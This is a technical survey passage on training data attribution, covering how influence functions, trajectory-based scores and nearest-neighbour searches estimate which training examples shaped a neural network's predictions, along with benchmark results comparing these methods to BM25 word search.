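In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), Basu, Pope and Feizi compared influence scores with the results of retraining to test how much it matters that a deep network's loss surface is not a single bowl. The scores were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. For some networks, accurate scores also required weight decay, a penalty during training that keeps the parameters small. This is mathematically plausible because the penalty, like damping, adds a constant to the curvature in every direction.

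*If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?* (Bae et al., 2022) identifies what influence scores estimate when they fail to match retraining. They approximate a procedure that starts from the trained network and raises its loss on one example, while penalising changes to its outputs on the training data and large changes to its parameters. The scores predicted the result of this procedure quite well, even for networks where they predicted retraining badly. Damping explains part of the mismatch with retraining, because it moves the scores away from the leave-one-out effect.

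For a deep network, the score roughly estimates how the prediction would change if the network unlearned one example and otherwise stayed as it is. This may be more useful to the rejected loan applicant than an estimate of what retraining would do, since it concerns the network that rejected her. But it could mislead a developer who wants to know whether deleting a record and retraining will fix a fault.

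### One example against the noise of training

The random seed used to train a neural network sets the initial parameters and the order of the examples, so two runs with different seeds produce somewhat different models even on identical data. These differences can be much larger than the effect of a single example.

Suppose that removing one record lowers the log-probability of the model's answer by 0.01 on average, and that changing the random seed makes it vary with a standard deviation of 0.2. If we train one model with the record and one without it, using different seeds, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 0.28, which hides the effect. We would need to average the differences from 800 such pairs just to reduce the standard error to 0.01, the size of the effect. These numbers are invented, but Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Mlodozeniec and colleagues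 (2025) showing that the leave-one-out effect is highly sensitive to the randomness of retraining.

One option is to average influence scores over many seeds. Like averaged feature attributions, these averages describe the data's typical effect, not its effect on the model in use. Another option is to hold the chance events fixed by keeping the same initial parameters and order of examples, then ask where this particular run would have ended without one example. The answer is a single number, apart from small rounding differences on the hardware, and can be estimated by following the run step by step.

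### Following the training run

TracIn, described earlier, already adds up an example's contributions over the steps that used it. But it treats each contribution as permanent, when later steps may undo it. A fuller formula, which Hara and colleagues introduced in 2019, tracks what happens to the contribution afterwards. If training used example z at step s and ended at step T, the estimated effect of skipping z at that step is

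$$\eta_s\,\nabla L(z_{test},\theta_T)^\top\Big[\prod_{t=s+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_t H_t)\Big]\nabla L(z,\theta_s)$$

The right-hand gradient gives the direction in which z moved the parameters. Each factor in the bracket then shrinks or stretches that displacement according to the curvature at a later step. The left-hand gradient converts the resulting displacement into a change in the test loss.

In a direction with curvature 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, each later step multiplies the displacement by 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8, so only 11 per cent of it remains after ten steps, whereas in a flat direction all of it remains. If the same example contributes equally at every step of a very long run, the remaining amounts add up to 0.1 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 0.5. This is 1 divided by the curvature, the same factor that the influence function uses. The influence function is therefore the special case of a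 long enough run under constant curvature.

Multiplying matrices for every step of a real run takes too much computation. SOURCE, by Bae and colleagues (2024), divides the run into a few segments and treats the learning rate η and the curvature μ as constant within each. A segment of Δ steps then needs only one factor per direction:

$$\frac{1-(1-\eta\mu)^{\Delta}}{\mu}$$

For a short segment this is close to ηΔ, the weight that TracIn would give, and for a long one it approaches 1/μ. MAGIC, by Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), avoids assuming constant curvature by differentiating through the entire training run. Both methods should come closer to the true effect than an ordinary influence function. Sindlinger and colleagues left them out of their tests because neither scales well to many test inputs.

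Step-by-step methods also have errors. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured them by rerunning the training with one example left out of one step and everything else unchanged. Their main finding concerns the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Hara's formula assumes plain gradient descent, but engineers train almost all modern networks with AdamW. AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and uses them to set a different step size for each parameter. Deng and colleagues derived a version of the formula for AdamW and compared it with Hara's. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance.

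| Model and data | Plain formula, highest learning rate | AdamW formula, highest learning rate | Plain formula, lowest learning rate | AdamW formula, lowest learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, digits | 0.075 | 0.205 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.015 | 0.090 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.372 | 0.734 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), instructions | 0.156 | 0.276 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

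The AdamW formula gives a higher correlation in every case. Its largest relative gain is sixfold, for the convolutional network, but this only raises the correlation from 0.015 to 0.090, which is still nearly useless. Lowering the learning rate also raises the correlation in every case, and by more than changing the formula does, except for GPT-2. The formula approximates each step by a straight line, which is less accurate for larger steps.

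These errors also build up over the rest of the run. The AdamW formula ranked the members of a batch almost perfectly at every learning rate when the examples were used in the last few steps, but did much worse for examples used early. A list of influential examples may therefore be more trustworthy for data that the model saw late. Deng and colleagues also derived an estimate of each score's error that needs no retraining, and its correlation with the true error was 0.83 to 0.89 across both digit networks. Software that lists influential examples could, in principle, use this estimate to flag the unreliable ones.

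The study is a preprint and does not test SOURCE or MAGIC. It also measures only the effect of skipping an example at one step. Training often uses the same example several times, so a correct score for one step does not give the effect of removing the example altogether.

### Examples that matter only together

Near-identical training records each have almost no leave-one-out effect, even if removing all of them would change the answer. These near-zero scores are correct, but they don't show that the records had nothing to do with the prediction.

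Such cases are common in language models, because any well-known fact appears in thousands of training documents. *Most Influential Subset Selection* showed that the problem also occurs without duplicates. Even in linear regression, adding up the scores of individual examples can pick the wrong group to remove. Better estimates of the leave-one-out effect don't help, because even exact effects can pick the wrong group when added up. Researchers can instead remove whole groups and retrain, but there are far too many possible groups to test them all, so they have to choose which ones to try.

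A reader who sees a document next to a model's answer will probably think the answer came from it. That could mean the document states the fact, or that it caused the answer. A document may state that Warsaw is the capital of Poland and have had no effect, because the model had already learned it elsewhere. Another document may never mention Poland and still have made the model more inclined to answer "Warsaw" to any question about a capital. Anyone can check whether a document states a fact by reading it, but to show that it caused an answer we have to change the training data. Researchers usually test influence scores on language models by checking whether the documents state the fact, and then draw conclusions about what caused the answer.

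### Training with and without a grammatical pattern

Sindlinger and colleagues designed a test that involves both. They chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern, and used an automatic parser to find every training sentence that contained it. They then trained two models from the same initial parameters, one on the full data and the other on the data without those sentences. The models used the architecture of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and the largest training set had 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

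To test whether a model had learned a pattern, the researchers gave it pairs of sentences that differed only in that pattern, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and checked which sentence it assigned the higher probability. They kept only the pairs that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. For these pairs, there is good evidence that the removed sentences, taken together, led the full model to the right answer.

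Finally, they scored a sample of five million training sentences with three influence methods: gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC. They ranked the sentences by their influence on the correct member of the pair minus their influence on the incorrect one, and counted how many of the top ten had the property. The results below are for the largest models.

| Property | Example of a correct and an incorrect sentence | Accuracy with and without the data | Best share of the top ten with the property |
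|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1% and 91.3% | 86% |
| Question word order | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% and 44.5% | at most 51% |
| Words that need a negation | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% and 54.0% | at most 51% |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself / The boy hurt herself | 75.0% and 49.9% | 30% |
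| Facts, general corpus | Warsaw as the capital of Poland | 18.8% and 15.1% | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | the same kind | 20.5% and 17.3% | 26% |

K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns and TrackStar on facts, while gradient similarity, which ignores curvature, was the weakest throughout.

The results for facts are the least reliable. Removing the sentences that mentioned both entities of a fact (and, for rarer entities, either one) lowered accuracy by less than four points. The full model answered correctly where the filtered model did not for only 52 facts in the general corpus and 261 in Wikipedia. The filtered model sometimes did better, because removing "Warsaw" from the data also removed a plausible wrong answer to questions about other capitals.

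For grammar, most of the other sentences in the top ten contained part of the pattern. "The boy hurt himself" might bring up "the boy hurt his knee", which has no reflexive pronoun but does have a masculine pronoun that refers back to a boy. For words such as "anymore", the list included sentences with only a negation or only a word of that type. These sentences could easily have helped the model learn the pattern.

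For facts, the researchers examined the Wikipedia sentences that K-FAC ranked as most influential. Only 19 per cent of the top ten sentences mentioned both entities, and 66 per cent mentioned just one, such as Paris without France. This too may be less of a failure than it seems. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work in which models recalled some facts whose two entities never occurred together in the training data, perhaps because the models had a general preference for the right answer. If a model knows that Paris is in France in this way, sentences about Paris alone helped shape its prediction.

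But some of the retrieved sentences look like by-products of the method. About 22 per cent were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this to scaling all gradients to the same length. In a very short text, a single name makes up most of the gradient, so scaling the gradient up gives that name a lot of weight.

The filtering experiment shows that a group of sentences caused an ability, but the share of the top ten measures only how many of the retrieved sentences belong to that group. Nobody removed the retrieved sentences and retrained the model, so a low share could mean either that the scores failed to pick out the cause or that the model had also learned from sentences outside the group. The study used one seed per training-set size, and its models are very small by today's standards.

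Such lists are also limited as explanations because the ranking relied on having a matched incorrect sentence and knowing which of the two was correct, information a user normally doesn't have. Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone gave similar results for "there" sentences, question word order and facts, but it was not enough for reflexive pronouns and words that need a negation.

### A search by shared words

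Sindlinger and colleagues also ran BM25, a standard search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, without using the model. In the test on reflexive pronouns, all of BM25's top ten sentences contained a reflexive pronoun, compared with 30 per cent for the best influence method. BM25 equalled the best method on question word order and did worse on everything else.

BM25 does well on reflexives because the two sentences in a pair differ only in "himself" and "herself", so subtracting one BM25 score from the other leaves a search for the word "himself". The same subtraction makes BM25 worse on facts. Subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" leaves a search for "France", which finds sentences about France whether or not they mention Paris. When the researchers used only the correct statement as the query, BM25 did much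 better on facts.

Earlier comparisons on facts also favoured word search. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Akyürek and colleagues in which BM25 outperformed TracIn, and a 2025 study by Chang and colleagues in which BM25 found more statements of the queried facts than TrackStar did. They also cite Ruis and colleagues (2025), who applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters and found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases.

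A search formula that doesn't use the model returns the same list for every model, including one that answers wrongly or is untrained, so it cannot show what a particular model learned. If it still scores highest on a test of influence scores, the test is probably measuring whether documents state the relevant fact.

### Fifty documents for one invented fact

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, built a benchmark called CATT to find out why influence methods miss such documents. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, on documents they had written about invented facts, so the model could not have learned those facts anywhere else. In one task, a made-up function returns the same made-up value for every input. Each document explains one function in about 140 words, in a format such as a tutorial, test file or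 cheat sheet. The test question uses a phrase that never appears in those documents ("The output of … is"). In the other task, the model learns rules for sending items to one of two queues, for example that a suitcase with a red strap goes to the queue called Birch.

The researchers taught the model 50 facts and varied the number of documents per fact, N, from 1 to 50. They measured recall, the fraction of the N documents about the fact in question that appear in the top N of the ranking. A random ranking would score 0.02 for every N.

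With one document per function, TRAK had a recall of about 0.9 and EK-FAC 0.70. With 50 documents per function, TRAK's recall fell below 0.1 and EK-FAC's fell to 0.45. The other gradient-based methods, including TracIn and a simplified SOURCE, never rose above 0.35. Yu and colleagues also added distractors, sentences that copied the wording of the test question but were about another function. These reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero whatever the number of documents. On the queue task, no gradient-based method had a recall above 0.32. BM25 did well throughout because the function names and the words in the rules are distinctive.

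With five or more documents per function and no distractors, the models answered every test question correctly, so they had not failed to learn. But every model trained for about 1,000 steps, so repetitions of each document fell from 200 to 4 as the number of documents rose. Some of the drop in recall may therefore come from fewer repetitions rather than from redundancy itself.

Part of the drop may also reflect accurate scoring. When 50 documents state the same fact, removing one leaves 49, so the leave-one-out effect of each must be tiny, and an accurate estimate would give each a low score. Recall, however, measures whether a method finds the documents that state the fact. The fact has no other source in this benchmark, so those documents did cause the answer as a group, but any one of them may have been unnecessary.

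### Lost among the tokens

Still, Yu and colleagues show that much of the failure comes from how the scores are computed. A language model learns from a document by predicting each token from those before it, and the document's gradient is the average of the gradients for these predictions. Each document in CATT has roughly 250 tokens, and only a few of those tokens state what the function returns. Averaging dilutes the gradients from these few tokens with those from the many tokens in headings, examples and filler.

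The usual loss makes the dilution worse. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next, and let u be its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The standard loss, called cross-entropy, can be written in terms of u:

$$L_{CE} = -\log p = \log(1+e^{-u}), \qquad \frac{dL_{CE}}{du} = -(1-p)$$

If we use the negative log-odds as the loss instead, so that L is simply −u, the derivative is −1 for every token. It follows that

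$$\nabla L_{CE} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

Both gradients point in the same direction, but cross-entropy shrinks the gradient of any token that the model predicts confidently. A token with p = 0.99 keeps a hundredth of its gradient, while one with p = 0.2 keeps four-fifths, 80 times as much. After fine-tuning, the model confidently predicts the tokens that state the fact, so the part of the document that taught it the answer contributes almost nothing to the score.

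Yu and colleagues therefore made two changes: they computed the document gradients from the log-odds, and they averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one setting, with 50 documents per function and distractors, they applied both to the dot product of gradients:

| Tokens averaged | Recall with cross-entropy | Recall with log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Ten highest | 0.30 | 1.00 |

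Across all settings, the two changes together raised recall by from 35 percentage points (for TrackStar) to 72 (for the dot product). In one example from the queue task, item names scored highest with cross-entropy, and a relevant document ranked 1,499th out of 1,500. With log-odds, the words for the outcome scored highest, and the document rose to 12th.

The factor 1 − p comes from the loss that the model was trained on, though, so it is not a mistake. Giving slightly more weight to a token that the finished model already predicts well would change very little, because 1 − p is now small. The token affected the model earlier in training, when p was still low. Without the factor, the score no longer estimates the leave-one-out effect in the finished model, and good recall on CATT cannot show whether it finds causes instead. The words that the new scores favour match the answer, so a word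 search such as BM25 could have found them. BM25 took about six seconds on an ordinary processor, while computing EK-FAC and two simpler gradient scores, token by token, took almost 22 hours on a graphics card for 2,500 documents.

The researchers ran a causal test on FTRACE-TREX, an existing benchmark of real facts. They removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model with eight seeds, and measured how far its accuracy on the facts fell. A larger fall means a better method. When they removed the most documents, switching to log-odds increased the fall from 8 to 40 per cent for TRAK, and making both changes increased it from 30 to 46 per cent for EK-FAC and from 7 to 23 per cent for the dot product.

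This is much stronger evidence than recall, because it shows that the new scores find documents the model relied on. The test also addresses two of the earlier doubts by removing documents in groups and averaging over seeds. But only the change of loss clearly passed. Averaging only the top ten tokens, which had helped a lot on CATT, changed the results by no more than six points in either direction. And because the documents were removed together, a large fall in accuracy is little evidence about the top-ranked document, which is probably the one a user would read.

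### Rankings that change with the task

A method that is good at tracing facts may do badly on other tasks. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared influence methods with simpler alternatives on three practical tasks: choosing training data, finding toxic examples hidden in a training set, and tracing facts to their sources.

For the facts, they tried to remove BM25's advantage by changing names in the supporting documents, for instance from Microsoft to Google, so that the documents no longer shared those names with the queries. For toxicity, they hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. In a harder version, the harmless set also included polite refusals of toxic requests, which look much like the unsafe examples but which a developer wants to keep.

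The table shows results for Llama models with 8 billion parameters. LESS is a gradient method adapted to the Adam family of optimisers. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The toxicity scores summarise precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

| Method | MMLU accuracy after training on the chosen data | Toxic examples | Toxic examples among refusals | Facts: recall in the top 50 |
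|---|---|---|---|---|
| LESS | 60.0% | 0.627 | 0.372 | 0.491 |
| Gradient cosine | 58.4% | 0.567 | 0.442 | 0.626 |
| Gradient dot product | not tested | 0.371 | 0.234 | 0.226 |
| Similarity of representations | 61.2% | 0.989 | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| BM25 | 59.5% | not tested | not tested | 0.313 |
| Random choice | 60.2% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

LESS does better than the gradient cosine at choosing data and finding toxic examples, but worse on facts and when refusals are present. BM25 does very well on CATT, but when the names no longer match, it finds only half as many supporting documents as the gradient cosine. Earlier studies may therefore have disagreed about word search less because of the influence methods than because of how many words the query and the right documents shared.

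The gradient methods were not worth the extra computation for choosing training data. Gradient cosine used 11 times as much computation as random selection and produced a slightly worse model on MMLU and both of the other target tests. For detecting toxicity, the existing safety classifier WildGuard scored 0.827 without refusals and 0.817 with them. The influence methods' scores fell much more when refusals were included, because these methods often flagged refusals as toxic.

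None of these scores directly measures causation. The toxicity scores measure whether a flagged example is actually unsafe, the fact scores whether a document contains the (altered) fact, and the MMLU column whether the chosen data makes a good training set. A refusal that an influence method wrongly flags as toxic may still have had a large effect on how the model handles toxic requests. Jiao and colleagues therefore also removed the 30 examples that LESS ranked as most toxic and retrained the model, which became safer. This result matters most to a developer with a fault to fix, and it required one retraining run.

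## What do nearest neighbours show, and do they explain the model?

When Jiao and colleagues hid toxic examples among harmless ones, ranking the training data by similarity of representations found the toxic ones better than any influence method did. This ranking needs no gradients and no record of the training run, and it takes a fraction of a second per input. It does not estimate what would have happened without an example, but a user may easily read it as a list of influential examples because it looks just like one.

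### From an input to its neighbours

A nearest-neighbour search encodes the input and the whole training set, then returns the k examples with the closest representations, along with their labels. The representations usually come from the last hidden layer, and there are several ways to measure how close two of them are. If h is the representation of the input and h′ that of a training example, the usual measures are the Euclidean distance, the dot product and the cosine:

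$$\lVert h-h'\rVert, \qquad \langle h,h'\rangle=\sum_i h_i h'_i, \qquad \cos(h,h')=\frac{\langle h,h'\rangle}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert h'\rVert}$$

A close neighbour has a small Euclidean distance, or a large dot product or cosine. The cosine depends only on the directions of the two vectors, whereas the dot product also grows with their length. Suppose the input's representation is (1, 1) and there are three training examples:

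| Training example | Euclidean distance | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0.5) | **0.5** | 1.5 | 0.95 |
| B = (3, 3) | 2.83 | 6 | **1.00** |
| C = (10, 0) | 9.06 | **10** | 0.71 |

Each measure picks a different nearest neighbour. The dot product gives the strangest result because it ranks C above an exact copy of the input, whose dot product with the input is only 2.

The neighbours also depend on which layer is used to find them. Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025), in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*, took a photograph of a blue car and looked up its neighbours at different layers of ResNet18, an image network with 20 convolutional layers. In the first layers, the neighbours mostly shared the photograph's blue and white colouring but little of its structure. The middle layers returned cars with a similar bonnet, headlights and visible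 tyres. In the deepest layers, some neighbours had little in common with the photograph except being vehicles with wheels. Layer 15 returned images from several other classes, and it is unclear why.

A user who saw only one of these lists might conclude that the network relies on colour, or on headlights, or on wheels. Each list is accurate for one layer but does not describe the whole computation. Dong and colleagues inferred a good deal from such lists, for instance that the network relied on facial structure to recognise a cat, but they did not test this by altering the cat's face.

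### What the labels and distances add

A rejected loan applicant's nearest neighbours are the past cases the model encodes most similarly to hers, and their labels show whether those borrowers repaid. If all ten neighbours defaulted, the training data supports the rejection. If six defaulted and four repaid, the support is weak, even though the feature attribution might be the same in both cases.

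Neighbours can also show that an input is unlike anything in the training data, but the list alone is not enough. A search for the ten closest examples always returns ten, even if someone gives a photograph of a frog to a network that reads house numbers. To judge how well the neighbours match the input, the user needs to compare them with the neighbours of ordinary inputs.

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, turned this comparison into a score. Their method finds the k nearest training examples at every layer of the network and counts how many of them disagree with a candidate label. For an input x and a label j, the count is

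$$\alpha(x,j)=\sum_{\text{layers }\lambda}\big|\{\,i\in\Omega_\lambda : i\neq j\,\}\big|$$

where Ω_λ is the collection of the neighbours' labels at layer λ. They then compute the same count for a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples that the network did not train on, using each example's true label. The support for label j is the share of calibration examples whose count is at least as high:

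$$p_j(x)=\frac{|\{\alpha\in A:\alpha\ge\alpha(x,j)\}|}{|A|}$$

With four layers and k = 75, for example, an input has 300 neighbours. Suppose 30 of them have a label other than "stop sign", and 600 of 750 calibration images have at least 30 neighbours whose labels differ from the image's true label. The support for "stop sign" is then 600/750, or 0.8. The method predicts the label with the most support, and Papernot and McDaniel call that label's support the prediction's credibility.

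They tested the method on handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs, and its accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the original network's. They also gave the digit network images of letters, to which no digit label applies. The method's average credibility was 6 per cent, while the network's average probability for its chosen label was 33 per cent. When they gave the house-number network photographs of animals and vehicles, the averages were 15 and 52 per cent.

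These pairs of figures exaggerate the gap because they are on different scales. The network's output is meant to be the probability that it is right, whereas credibility is a rank among calibration images and is often well below 100 per cent even for ordinary inputs that the method classifies correctly. An average credibility of 6 per cent is still a strong warning, because if the calibration images resemble those in use, no more than about a tenth of ordinary inputs should have a credibility of 10 per cent or less.

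Comparing layers can also show where a prediction goes wrong. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered slightly to make the network misclassify it. Papernot and McDaniel found that such an image often has neighbours from its true class in the early layers and from the wrong class in later ones. By counting the early layers' neighbours, their method raised accuracy from 3.0 to 74.5 per cent for one kind of attack on traffic signs, but accuracy reached only 13.6 per cent for another. An attacker who knows that the method uses neighbours can also alter an image to change which neighbours it has. When Papernot and McDaniel altered images of house numbers so that the first layer's representation matched an image of another class, they fooled the method 70 per cent of the time, though this took changes so large that people would find many of the images ambiguous too.

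The neighbours are more open to interpretation as an explanation. Stock and Cissé found that a well-known image network classified a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball", and took this as a sign of racial bias. Papernot and McDaniel looked up the ten nearest training images with that label. Seven showed black players and three showed white players, and many of the ten showed a ball of a similar colour in the air, as in the photograph. When they cropped out the ball, the prediction changed to "racket", and the nearest images showed white tennis players dressed in white on green lawns.

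The neighbours suggested that the ball might matter, but the crop tested whether it did, and a feature attribution might have highlighted the ball just as well. The count of seven black players is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the basketball images show black players. Because the search covered only images with the predicted label, it could not show whether images with other labels were closer.

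### Close to the input, but without influence

Nearest neighbours show which examples the network represents most similarly to the input, but an example can be close to the input without having caused the prediction. The search would work equally well on examples the network wasn't trained on. For instance, a hospital could use its network to find similar patients in another hospital's records, even though those records couldn't have affected the prediction.

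The mathematics of the last layer shows what distance leaves out. Suppose that this layer multiplies the representation h by a matrix of weights and converts the result into a probability for each label. Define the residual r as the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the example's label and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is then the product of r and h, and the dot product of two examples' gradients splits in the same way:

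$$\langle\nabla L(z),\nabla L(z')\rangle=\langle r,r'\rangle\,\langle h,h'\rangle$$

*Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) derives the corresponding result for cosines in logistic regression. The first factor compares the model's errors on the two examples. The second is the similarity of their representations, which is all that a nearest-neighbour search uses. If the model predicts a training example's label with near certainty, its error on that example is almost zero, so gradient methods give the example almost no influence, however close it is.

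In the earlier four-point example, three training points tie as nearest to a new input at x = 1. Removing one of them lowers the prediction a lot, but removing either of the other two raises it slightly. The most influential point, (2, 2), is the farthest from that input.

An influence score near zero doesn't prove that a neighbour had no effect on the model. The example may have changed the model a lot early in training, or determined its answer together with near-duplicates. A nearest-neighbour search would at least find such examples, but it can't show which ones mattered.

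Some researchers therefore claim less for neighbours. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model that can retrieve training data similar to its output. The paper states that the model represents the retrieved data and the output similarly, but that the data need not have influenced the output. It counts the retrieval as meaningful if the similarity scores reflect the model's own representation rather than an outside measure, which is always the case when the search uses the encoder that feeds the prediction. By this standard, neighbours can be faithful if they are not presented as causes.

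### Early tests of similarity and influence

Hanawa and colleagues compared similarity measures with gradient-based ones on image, text and table data, using three tests that they considered minimal requirements. In the first, they ranked the training examples with a trained network and again with a randomly initialised one. If the rankings are nearly the same, the measure provides little information about the trained model. The other two tests concern whether the explanation would convince a user. In the second, they checked whether the top-ranked example had the label that the model predicted. In the third, they merged the original classes at random into two large ones, trained a network on those, and checked whether the top-ranked example came from the same original class as the input. They included this test because an image of a frog, for example, is a poor explanation for why a cat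 is an animal.

The table gives the average success rates.

| Measure | Passed the randomisation test | Same label | Same original class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance, raw inputs | no | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Euclidean distance, last layer | yes | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Cosine, last layer | yes | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine, all layers | no | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Dot product, last layer | no | 0.579 | 0.284 |
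| Influence function | yes | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| RelatIF | yes | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Gradient cosine | yes | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Hanawa and colleagues recommend the gradient cosine, which came first in both tests of plausibility. Its near-perfect score for labels is partly a result of how it is calculated. As Hanawa and colleagues show, two examples with the same label always have residuals that point in broadly the same direction, while the residuals of examples with different labels can point in opposite directions. They also found that the residuals alone did no better than chance at finding the right original class.

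The dot product and the influence function did badly because a few examples with very long vectors rank highest every time, the same problem that led Barshan and colleagues to propose RelatIF. An example whose vector is 50 times as long as the others outranks a perfect match of ordinary length if its cosine is just over 0.02.

But a low score for labels doesn't show that the influence function measures influence wrongly. Koh and Liang found pictures of dogs that helped a network to recognise a clownfish, and the label test would count such pictures as failures. The test of faithfulness is weak, because a measure can depend on the model without identifying anything that caused the prediction. The cosine over all layers shows the risk of relying on plausibility, because it had the second-best score for original classes but on some datasets gave much the same ranking for a trained network as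 for a random one.

In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, Pezeshkpour, Wallace and colleagues (2021) used BERT on the same two tasks as Han and colleagues, sentiment analysis and natural-language inference, but went further by retraining the model. For 50 test inputs, they removed the 50 or 500 training examples that each method ranked highest, and measured how far the probability of the originally predicted label fell after retraining. In a separate experiment, they took HANS sentence pairs that the model had wrongly labelled as entailment and measured how many words the two texts in the top-ranked training example shared.

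| Method | Sentiment: fall after removing 50 | Sentiment: 500 | Inference: 50 | Inference: 500 | Word overlap of the top example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.029 | 0.40 |
| Euclidean distance | 0.028 | 0.540 | 0.102 | 0.266 | 0.56 |
| Cosine | 0.072 | 0.430 | 0.088 | 0.306 | 0.56 |
| Influence function | 0.054 | 0.526 | 0.042 | 0.407 | 0.43 |
| RelatIF | 0.071 | 0.537 | 0.068 | 0.347 | 0.55 |
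| Gradient cosine | 0.082 | 0.528 | 0.030 | 0.279 | 0.55 |

Nearest neighbours do affect the prediction, at least in groups of 500. On sentiment, removing the 500 nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance lowered the probability by 0.54, slightly more than removing the 500 most influential examples. On inference, removing the examples chosen by influence functions lowered it more than removing neighbours when 500 were removed, but less when 50 were. *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (2021) also reports that removing nearest neighbours has nearly the same effect as removing highly influential points. These results are little evidence about the three or four examples that a user would read. Even with 50 examples removed, some of the falls on both tasks were no larger than those from random removal.

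The comparison also favours the neighbours somewhat, because Pezeshkpour and colleagues calculated the gradients only for the last layer, where each gradient is just a residual times the representation. They did this to save computation, since scoring a single test input with the top five layers took about five minutes, while a similarity search took less than a ten-thousandth of a second. They had found that the last layer alone gave nearly the same ranking as the top five, but nobody tested the full network.

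The word-overlap results are the best evidence here that neighbours reveal something about the model. Han and colleagues had suspected that BERT treated shared words as a sign of entailment. Overlap was clearly above chance among the model's own nearest neighbours and for the two normalised gradient methods, but raw influence scores barely showed this pattern. Neighbours chosen using Sentence-BERT, a separate text encoder not trained on the task, had an overlap of 0.38 to 0.39, no more than random examples. So the pattern came from how the fine-tuned model grouped sentences, and an ordinary search for similar texts would have missed it.

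### Twelve methods on seven language models

Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that rankings by similarity and by gradients were only modestly correlated, even though removing the top examples from either ranking had similar effects. In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) examined this puzzle in newer language models. They compared 12 methods from four families, which use gradients, the model's internal states, the representations of a separate embedding model, or word overlap (including BM25). They fine-tuned seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on each of five tasks, including mathematics, coding and reading comprehension, and scored 1,000 documents for each combination of model and task.

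They measured agreement between two methods in three ways. *Representational alignment* compares how the methods arrange the documents. Each method gives a table K of similarities between every pair of documents, and the measure is the cosine between the two tables, after centring:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\langle K_1,K_2\rangle}{\lVert K_1\rVert\,\lVert K_2\rVert}$$

*Functional alignment* is the correlation between the two methods' rankings of all the documents for a given test input. *Cross-method predictability* is how accurately a small logistic regression can predict which of two random documents one method ranks higher, using only the difference between the other method's scores. A separate regression is trained for each test input, and guessing would be right half the time.

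Agreement between families was low by all three measures and varied little across models. The rank correlation between gradient methods and embedding models was negligible. Predictability was consistently above 75 per cent only within a family. Between families, it exceeded 65 per cent only for word overlap paired with embedding models. Even within the gradient family, the full rankings often had little in common.

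Earlier studies found that methods with such different rankings do about equally well on practical tasks. This may be because most of a ranking doesn't matter. Suppose that ten of 1,000 documents are relevant, and two methods both put these ten at the top but order the other 990 at random. Both do the task perfectly, yet their rank correlation is only about 0.03. This is probably not the full explanation, because Schoenegger and Roth also used a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list, and agreement between families was weak by that measure too. The methods may also find different documents that are equally useful. If 20 documents contain a fact and each method finds ten, both get the same score even if their lists don't overlap.

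Schoenegger and Roth favour a third explanation, that the methods agree on which of two documents matters more even where their full rankings differ. They present this as a hypothesis, since they did not measure performance on any task. However, for a single test input, the share of pairs on which two methods agree is (1 + τ)/2, where τ is Kendall's rank correlation, one of their measures of functional alignment. Agreement on pairs is therefore nearly the same thing as correlation of the full rankings. The exception is that the logistic regression can learn a negative weight, so it scores perfectly even if one method reverses the other's order.

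Plain gradient similarity and a Hessian-adjusted score had high predictability but an average correlation near zero, which suggests that the two methods give similar rankings in some cases and nearly opposite ones in others. Someone selecting training data could perhaps correct for this, but a user who reads the top five documents could not.

In 60 comparisons of neighbour lists examined by hand, BM25 often picked up repeated wording in the prompts. The gradient, internal-state and embedding methods sometimes put refusals of unsafe requests next to answers about the model's knowledge cutoff date, although the topics are unrelated. A developer might find it useful to learn that a model represents these as one kind of reply. But the separate embedding model grouped them too, so the grouping isn't necessarily specific to the model under study.

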